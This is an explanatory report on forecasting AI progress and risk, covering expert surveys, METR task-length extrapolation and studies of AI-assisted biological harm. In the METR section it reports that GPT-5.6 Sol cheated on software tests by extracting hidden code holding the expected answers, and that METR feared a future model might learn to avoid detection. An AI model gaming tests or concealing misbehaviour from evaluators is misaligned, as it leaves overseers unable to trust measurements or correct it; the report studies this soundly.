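The tournament included few people who build AI systems. A project called AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its surveys include a question about when machines will outperform humans at every task. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, the latest available to Sarma and colleagues in early 2026.

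If forecasters used everything they knew, their revisions would average out to zero, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier should do so now. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates would therefore suggest that the previous forecasts were too late. One large revision is weaker evidence, since ChatGPT's success may have been a real surprise.

The same researchers gave a median date of 2116 for the automation of all human labour, down from 2164 a year earlier. That is 69 years after their 2047 estimate for human-level AI. Slow adoption could account for part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it, because employers would have good reason to use machines that do the work better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues also report that different wordings of the same definition could shift an answer by ten to 15 years. A legislator who reads that experts expect human-level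 AI by 2047 should check which question they answered.

### Forecasters against simple rules

The institute also compared the tournament's participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Neither the average superforecaster nor the average expert beat either rule.

The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. Someone drafting a law would do better to ask for the median of many forecasts than to rely on one adviser, and should ask an adviser who departs from the trend to justify doing so.

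The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe scores perfectly until one happens, but it does not help a government decide how much to spend on prevention. Even where there is a trend to extend, as with AI capability, forecasters have to decide how long it will last.

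### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions, then compared each group's forecasts of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about AI than the least accurate. A minister therefore can't settle the dispute over AI risk by adopting the view of whoever did best on the early questions.

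Forecasting skill may still be useful over long periods. The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their long-run beliefs, because nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are accurate. Thirty-eight questions measure skill only roughly, and a combined score for hydrogen prices and mathematics tests may be a poor guide to someone's judgment of AI. The effect of skill is also hard to detect among these participants, because nearly all of them were skilled and their abilities were fairly similar. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 below the median participant.

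On the AI questions alone, the experts did better, and they had also given higher estimates of risk. This is some reason to take their estimates more seriously, since a person who underestimates three years of progress will probably underestimate ten. But the benchmark questions tested only capability, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how armies, health services and governments would respond to a disaster. The two groups' forecasts differed even when both assumed that AGI had arrived.

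The case for trusting superforecasters on long-range questions is that their habit of looking for how often similar things have happened, then adjusting for what is different, should be useful at any horizon. Astral Codex Ten observes that the two groups gave similar answers where there was plenty of past data, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Forecasts of those events depend mostly on what the forecaster counts as similar. Comparing AI with earlier overhyped technologies leads to a low estimate of the risk, while comparing it with the arrival of a more capable species leads to a high one. Practice on short-run questions gives forecasters little feedback on that choice.

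The Forecasting Research Institute says there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to long horizons or to events unlike those of the past. All three doubts apply to a forecast of AI catastrophe. The proliferation specialists studied by Tetlock and colleagues kept an advantage for 25 years, but their subject changes slowly.

### The questions due in 2030

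The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Relying on one person makes the question easy to resolve, but the answer will depend on his opinion as well as on the technology.

Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research, the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American output from software and information services. The last two will begin to test forecasts of AI's effects on the economy, which the benchmark questions could not. Others cover global temperature, hydrogen prices, carbon capture, and solar and wind power. Both groups also expected about two international health emergencies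 with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030.

The institute plans to check whether the people who were accurate in the first two years are still accurate after eight, and whether those who do well over the longer period share a view of long-run risk. That would be much better evidence about ten-year forecasts than exists now. The catastrophe forecasts for 2030 will add little, because forecasts of 0.01% and 1% score almost the same if no catastrophe happens.

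## Extending the trend in AI task length by ten years

In the 2022 tournament, neither the average expert nor the average superforecaster beat a rule that extended the current trend. The AI trend that people most often extend is METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A legislator might try to forecast what AI will be able to do in 2036 by extending METR's trend ten years.

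### How METR measures task length

A model's task time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's 228 tasks mostly involve software and take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image-recognition model takes about four hours.

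METR times skilled people on a task and averages the times of those who succeed. When it has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the time. Each AI model tries each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, sets out the curve it fits to these results. In a slightly rearranged form it is:

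success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. METR picks the h and β that best match the model's passes and failures, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

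horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes and its 95% horizon is about five minutes. A headline that gives only "12 hours" is reporting the task length at which the model fails half the time.

### Readings at the edge of the test

The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last two readings come from *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder).

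| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
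| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Unreliable in this range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours | Depends on how METR counts cheating |

The 2025 figures are probably a little high, because METR's fitting method contained a mistake until 3 March 2026. The mistake made every curve too shallow, and correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

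A larger problem is that the suite has few tasks left that the best models fail. Only five of its tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. METR had timed people on five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and had estimated the rest. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. METR's best guess is that correcting for this noise would cut the leading models' horizons by around 30%, but it could not rule out a cut of 60% or none at all.

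Because there are so few hard tasks, small changes to the task set or the results have large effects on the estimated horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about seven, largely because the model had done very well on a handful of AI research tasks. METR also calculated that if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to nine. The model would have done strictly better, but the curve would have been steeper.

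GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different difficulty. METR (2026) reported that the model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested the same way. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's task length depends so heavily on how METR treats attempts to cheat that METR considers none of the values reliable.

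METR published a broader set of tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

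### The same line, drawn ten years further

The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. METR estimates it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons. METR's January 2026 data give a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period since 2019 and 88.6 days for the period since 2024. The projection is then:

horizon after T days = 16 hours × 2^(T / doubling time)

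The table starts from the 16 hours of Claude Mythos Preview and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every 88.6 days | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 hours | 280 hours | 5 |
| 2 | 210 hours | 2.4 working years | 23 |
| 5 | 5 working years | 13,000 working years | 2,600 |
| 10 | 3,200 working years | 20 billion working years | 6.5 million |

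These numbers show how sensitive the method is and are not a forecast. Twenty billion working years would keep everyone now employed on Earth busy for about six years, and it is hard to imagine a single task that long.

As with a yearly risk that grows, the starting point matters much less than the rate. If the true horizon today is eight hours, every projected horizon in the table halves. But METR estimates the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161 days, and the two ends of that interval give ten-year projections that differ 2,800-fold.

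The choice of tasks also changes the rate. On METR's previous suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found a 50% horizon of about three minutes that had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. Ten more years at that rate would bring it to only about 51 hours.

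A legislator can get a more useful answer by asking when the horizon will pass a particular level. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would reach one working year in about 1.7 years at the fast rate and 3.7 years at the slow one. That two-year gap is small enough to plan around, although both dates depend on the trend continuing.

### How far past technologies kept to their trends

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how quickly forecasts of this kind go wrong. They collected the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer, and modelled each one as a random walk with drift:

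y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n_t is a random shock. Shocks accumulate: if an unexpected invention makes solar panels much cheaper one year, the next year's change starts from the new, lower price. An ordinary trend line treats each shock as a temporary departure from a fixed path, so it understates the uncertainty of distant forecasts.

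The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. Farmer and Lafond derive the expected squared error:

E[(ℰ/K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The forecast error ℰ is in logarithms, and K̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The term τ comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. The resulting forecast error doubles when the time doubles, so its square grows as τ². The term is divided by m because a shorter data series makes the drift less certain. The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster having to estimate the size of the shocks from the same few observations.

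The typical error in a ten-year forecast is about four times K̂ when the forecast is based on 20 yearly changes, and nearly eight times K̂ when it is based on five. For transistors, where the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.24, the forecast cost would typically be off by a factor of about 2.7 with 20 yearly changes and 6.4 with five.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, predicted costs from cumulative production instead of from time. The two methods performed similarly, because production of most technologies also grows exponentially. Switching to another simple trend is therefore unlikely to remove much of the uncertainty.

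Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by using it from various past dates to forecast costs that they could look up. It worked well once they allowed one year's shock to carry over into the next. Some trends broke, but not badly or often enough to make forecasting useless. This is good evidence for taking trends seriously, although the researchers had dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because they showed no clear improvement. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out.

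METR's series is a much weaker basis for a ten-year forecast. The formula requires more than three yearly changes, and the data since 2024 contain about two. Using quarterly changes provides enough data for the formula, but the forecast then extends 40 steps from a trend estimated from about eight changes. Error in estimating the slope contributes 200 to the forecast error, compared with 40 from future shocks.

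The longer series, which starts in 2019, has about seven yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster tend to have larger shocks. If task length followed the same pattern, a ten-year projection at METR's slower rate would typically be too high or too low by a factor of about 400. This estimate is rough because the pattern comes from data on costs, and because task length has grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved.

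### What AI may break

Farmer and Lafond's method works best when the unit of measurement keeps its meaning. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same in 2010 as in 1960, but a television was not. An hour of human work, the unit METR uses, is also less fixed than a kilowatt-hour. When METR changed some tasks in its January update, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. If he is right, a straight line on METR's chart cannot show that capability itself is growing exponentially, or support claims about how many times better AI will be in 2036. His objection would not rule out forecasting when AI will reach a specified task length.

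The random walk also assumes a constant drift, but Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers train models on such problems by reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. This is much harder for work with no agreed right answer, so the faster trend may not extend to such work.

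Even a gradual change in the doubling time matters over ten years. If the doubling time started at 196.5 days and each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 5.4 years. That is impossible, so growth would have to slow before then. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the one before, the horizon after ten years would be about 17 working years, compared with 3,200 if the doubling time stayed constant.

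### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason to expect the trend to bend upward is that AI now does some of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

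Outsiders cannot check that last figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The dispute is also partly about which models to count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. He thinks that argument fails once unreleased models are counted.

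If research speed doubled only once, METR's line would become steeper but stay straight. The line would keep curving upward only if each improvement in AI sped up research by more than the added difficulty of the next improvement slowed it down. One year of data from one company is not enough to tell whether that will happen.

Earlier models made only small contributions to a well-known research contest to shorten the time needed to train a small language model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 a run to attempt it. Human contributors had spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. At best, AI was the cheaper option for budgets of up to about $3,300, and people achieved more for the same money above that.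 Contestants had already highly optimised the training by then, so AI might have had a larger advantage on easier research problems.

### Limits on money, power and chips

Developers have improved AI partly by spending more on computation, and they cannot keep raising that spending at the same rate for a decade. A training budget of $1 billion that tripled every year would reach $59 trillion after ten years, about half of the world's annual output. Power stations and chip factories also take years to build, so shortages of electricity or chips could slow progress sooner. Reinforcement learning may have temporarily sped up the trend, because developers could multiply their spending on it quickly while it was still a small part of the total.

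The effect of these limits depends on how much developers can achieve without more computation. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs. Better methods can therefore make up for some of the missing hardware, but researchers often need large experiments to discover them. Even if AI wrote code ten times faster, researchers would still have to wait for those experiments to finish.

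### Test tasks and real work

METR's older tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. Office work often depends on other people, and its goals may change halfway through. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in the company's own research, AI agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. By that measure, the 50% horizon was still below four hours, months after METR had reported one of at least 16 hours.

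In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from such data that projections based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do. This is a strong argument about what AI can do now, but if the lower trend rises at the same rate as METR's, AI will only reach each task length later. A horizon eight times shorter is three doublings behind, which is about nine months at METR's fast rate and 19 months at its slow one.

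Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He calculates that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. If growth stayed that slow, it would undermine any long-range use of METR's trend. But four months at one company is a short test, and OpenAI's success rate on the longer tasks nearly tripled between March and October.

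### Fast and slow forecasts

People who expected AI progress to stall have been wrong before. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that making models larger was bringing smaller gains, and many articles declared that AI had hit a wall. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* recounts that OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, with record scores on several of the hardest tests. Sutskever may have been right about size alone, since o3 owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning, but those who predicted a stall wrongly assumed that developers had no other way to improve their models.

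The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. The scenario is detailed enough to grade, and the project later found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, although most of the qualitative predictions for that year were on schedule.

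By November 2026 the critics disagreed about whether AI progress was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario or behind it. Mowshowitz put METR's finding about Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, and thought a simple extrapolation left less than a year until AI could fully drive its own improvement. Naam found that AI's performance on real work was falling ever further behind it. Both could be right, because Mowshowitz was looking at the speed of research inside one company and Naam at the length of job that AI could finish reliably, but the scenario depends on both advancing together.

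Crowd forecasts have moved in both directions too. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was decades away in 2020 and had come forward to about 2031 by the end of 2024. By July 2026 it had slipped to October 2032. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, gave three plausible outcomes for 2030 instead of a single date: progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. A law that works under only one of those outcomes could fail even within four years.

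### From longer tasks to more harm

Even a perfect forecast of task length would not predict most of the harm. The success rate needed depends on who is using the system. An attacker who can easily try again may need only a 50% success rate, since five independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. A hospital needs a system that almost never fails. Criminals could therefore find AI useful for a task years before hospitals trust it with work of the same length.

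Longer horizons add little to the danger from harmful tasks that are already short, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email, which takes a person a few minutes. Cheaper models could add a lot to that danger. Other attacks need laboratory skill, equipment or accomplices, which METR's software tasks don't measure. Longer horizons also help defenders. A thief could use a model that can spend 16 hours looking for a flaw in a bank's software, but the bank can run it first and repair what it finds.

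Task length is also a poor guide to malfunction. When METR calculates a horizon, it has to count a model's cheating as success or failure, or leave it out. For someone worried about AI acting against its operators' wishes, the cheating is more important than the horizon. The Decoder reports that METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was, because it suggested that people would notice more serious problems. METR added that a future model that misbehaved much less might worry it more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

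## Forecasting AI-assisted biological harm

METR's software tasks reveal little about the danger of biological attacks. To study it, researchers have asked experts to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic, tested AI models on virology, and watched novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help. AI did better on the written test than most experts had forecast, but it helped the novices less than most had forecast.

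### The risk experts gave for 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* was the largest study of expert views on the subject when it appeared in July 2025. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It also asked for forecasts that assumed particular AI capabilities or safeguards. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

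| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and legally required screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts forecast the risk for a single year. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the risk over a decade would be about 3% at 0.3% a year, about 14% at 1.5%, and about 4% at 0.4%. A legislator who accepted these numbers would have a strong case for requiring the safeguards.

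However, the estimates are too rough to read so closely. The median expert estimated a slightly lower risk from an AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza than from one that had passed a written test, though the first should be at least as worrying.

The 1.5% also reflects more than the danger the test result itself would add. The question assumed that AI would match the top virologists by early 2026. Anyone who put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% in that case must have thought the chance of a match was at most one in five, because otherwise that case alone would contribute more than 0.3%. Such a person would conclude from an early match that AI in general was advancing faster than expected, and some of the extra risk would come from other things such AI could do.

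### A test passed years early

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. According to TIME, the survey closed in February 2025. The institute worked with SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, and found that OpenAI's o3, released that April, already matched the virologists.

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to fit their specialities. The o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them.

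Part of the forecasters' error was underestimating what existing models could do. A model that Google released in February 2024 had outperformed the median virologist, but SecureBio had not yet published its results when the institute ran its survey. Governments could avoid some errors of this kind by testing current models before asking experts when a capability will arrive.

The test is a good measure, but a narrow one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, notes that the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material and measure knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Virologists who score 22% can still grow viruses because they can ask a colleague, look at the cells and try again. A model with twice their score can do these things only through someone who carries out its instructions.

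Developers nevertheless took such results seriously. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, which is a weaker claim than having found that the models would help. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria, but this does not show that users could carry them out.

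If forecasters had meant the 1.5% literally, they should have raised their estimates once o3 passed. A later survey suggests they didn't raise them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the institute questioned a panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists months after SecureBio published its results. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels differed, and some members of the second may not have known about o3. The institute has said it will ask the original experts again, which would be a better check.

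### Novices in a laboratory

Uplift is how much AI help raises a person's success at a task compared with other available tools. It can be large for novices on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level with a model's help. Hindustan Times reports that they scored 28% on a virology test, compared with 22% for the experts.

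In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit, tested whether novices would gain as much in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the developers' safety filters.

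Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions on how to do the tasks. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that resembles building a virus from its genetic code, although the virus they made cannot reproduce by itself. The table combines Hong and colleagues' main result with the task results in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

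| Task | Completed with AI | Completed with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row depends on nine people, four with AI and five without, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the estimate as tentative.

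People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These results fit a small benefit better than none, though they are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. The clearest gain was in growing cells, which more than half of the novices managed without AI. There was no gain in assembling DNA, which most novices could not do.

Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Knowing the work well may have made it hard for virologists to imagine how a beginner would struggle. But only 17 virologists took part, and the difference between their forecasts and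 the others' was not statistically significant.

### What the trial can rule out

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence against a modest effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the actual rates were so low that the trial had little power. A trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

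A doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying. Governments also need to worry more about exceptional people than about the average novice, since one exceptional person may be enough to cause an epidemic. AI might help someone with a biology degree more than it helps a novice, because that person can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that the trial directly tested only one kind of threat. Trials with teams of experts would be harder to design, and he wants researchers to start piloting them now.

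Active Site made the work easier than it would be in real life by supplying the equipment and materials, splitting the work into separate tasks, and using a virus that is simpler to make than influenza. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions, and received only four hours of training in using AI. About 40% of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Nobody yet knows whether AI would help a determined person more or less than such trials suggest.

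The models are also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that models had often given wrong advice. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for assembling DNA, only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Many of the others had failed before their practical skill could decide the result. The paper reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

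This makes a larger effect likely in a new trial, but it doesn't show how large. The people who found a workable plan may have been the more able ones, so their 41% success rate is probably too high for everyone else. Newer models still have trouble with laboratory judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether leading models could decide what to do next, given the records from 20 real laboratory decisions. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The test is small, comes from a start-up in the field, and grades answers against what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

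Developers launched four new frontier models during the trial, and its results appeared six months after it ended. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year. This trial cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with the possible losses from an unnecessary law or a missed danger, but it took a four-person team more than a year.

### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

If a future trial found a large uplift, a legislator would need to know how much it added to the risk of an epidemic. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk under different trial results. The median estimate for 2028 was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded with AI, 0.7% if 25% did (compared with 5% without AI), and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold increase in the success rate therefore raised the estimated risk only about fourfold. This may be partly because the question included accidental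 leaks, which could happen in existing laboratories regardless of novices' skill.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts the same conversion with an explicit model. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also proves useful in a study of attack planning. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies around two million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on a guess about how many people a very rare event would kill. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain, and the reviewers had no record of such attacks to check them against.

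Motive is one of the hardest links to estimate. Biologists have long been able to modify viruses, and very few people have tried to start an epidemic. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that many people might want to kill on this scale and that one of them will eventually do it if it becomes easy. If most people with the motive now lack the skill, giving everyone the skill would add more risk than past attacks suggest. But someone angry enough to want an epidemic may not have the patience for months of failed experiments.

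People other than lone amateurs also have a motive to cause biological harm. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who might have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. According to the Greek site enikos.gr, which summarized reporting by the *New York Times*, some requests appeared to come from state laboratories. States can hire virologists, so a trial with novices is a poor guide to how much AI would help them. Drew Endy, a Stanford biologist quoted in the same article, considers the effect of today's chatbots on the risk relatively limited and is more concerned about models trained directly on genetic data.

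An attacker also needs materials, which Active Site gave its participants. Companies make DNA to order, and in 2025 no law required them to check whether an order was dangerous. By November 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a story listed by Homeland Security Newswire. The experts' 0.4% estimate assumed a broader set of measures, namely screening of both customers and orders in the major economies, protection against tricks that get around a model's safeguards, and a ban on frontier models that anyone can download and modify. A legislator who adopts only one of these measures can't count on the whole reduction.

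Detection could stop an attack even if every other step has succeeded. A developer may notice a suspicious series of questions, or doctors may recognise an outbreak early enough to contain it. AI may also help with defence. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, partly to speed up work on vaccines. A forecast for 2036 should account for this benefit, though the forecasts for 2028 could reasonably leave most of it out.

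### Correcting a forecast without any events

Nobody can measure how often this chain of events is completed, because there is no known case of an AI-assisted epidemic. This lack of data allowed the forecasters' estimates to differ widely. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

Waiting will not settle such disagreements quickly. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at a constant 0.3%, another puts it at 1.5%, and ten years pass without one. The first forecast implied a 97% chance of that outcome, and the second an 86% chance. Someone who initially trusted both forecasters equally, and assumes one of them is right, should now give the first a 53% chance of being right. The odds in the first forecaster's favor would reach 20 to one only after nearly 250 years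 without an epidemic.

An epidemic would be more informative. If one happened in the first year, the same person should give the second forecaster an 83% chance of being right. But investigators might not be able to tell whether the virus escaped by accident or, if people released it deliberately, whether AI had made any difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses several AI models to update estimates of biological and other catastrophic risks every week. The estimates can reflect news quickly, but frequent updates don't solve the shortage of epidemics to base forecasts on, which limits human forecasters too.

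Forecasters can learn from the earlier links, where results arrive within months. They could predict how the next laboratory trial will turn out, or how many suspicious test orders DNA companies will miss. When 65 of Parry and colleagues' forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed. But they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything about epidemics. The 15 who had predicted the trial best ended with a median of 0.1%. Even a perfect record on laboratory trials, though, would not show whether they were right about who would attempt an attack or whether anyone would stop it.

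## Three estimates of catastrophic AI harm made in 2025 and 2026

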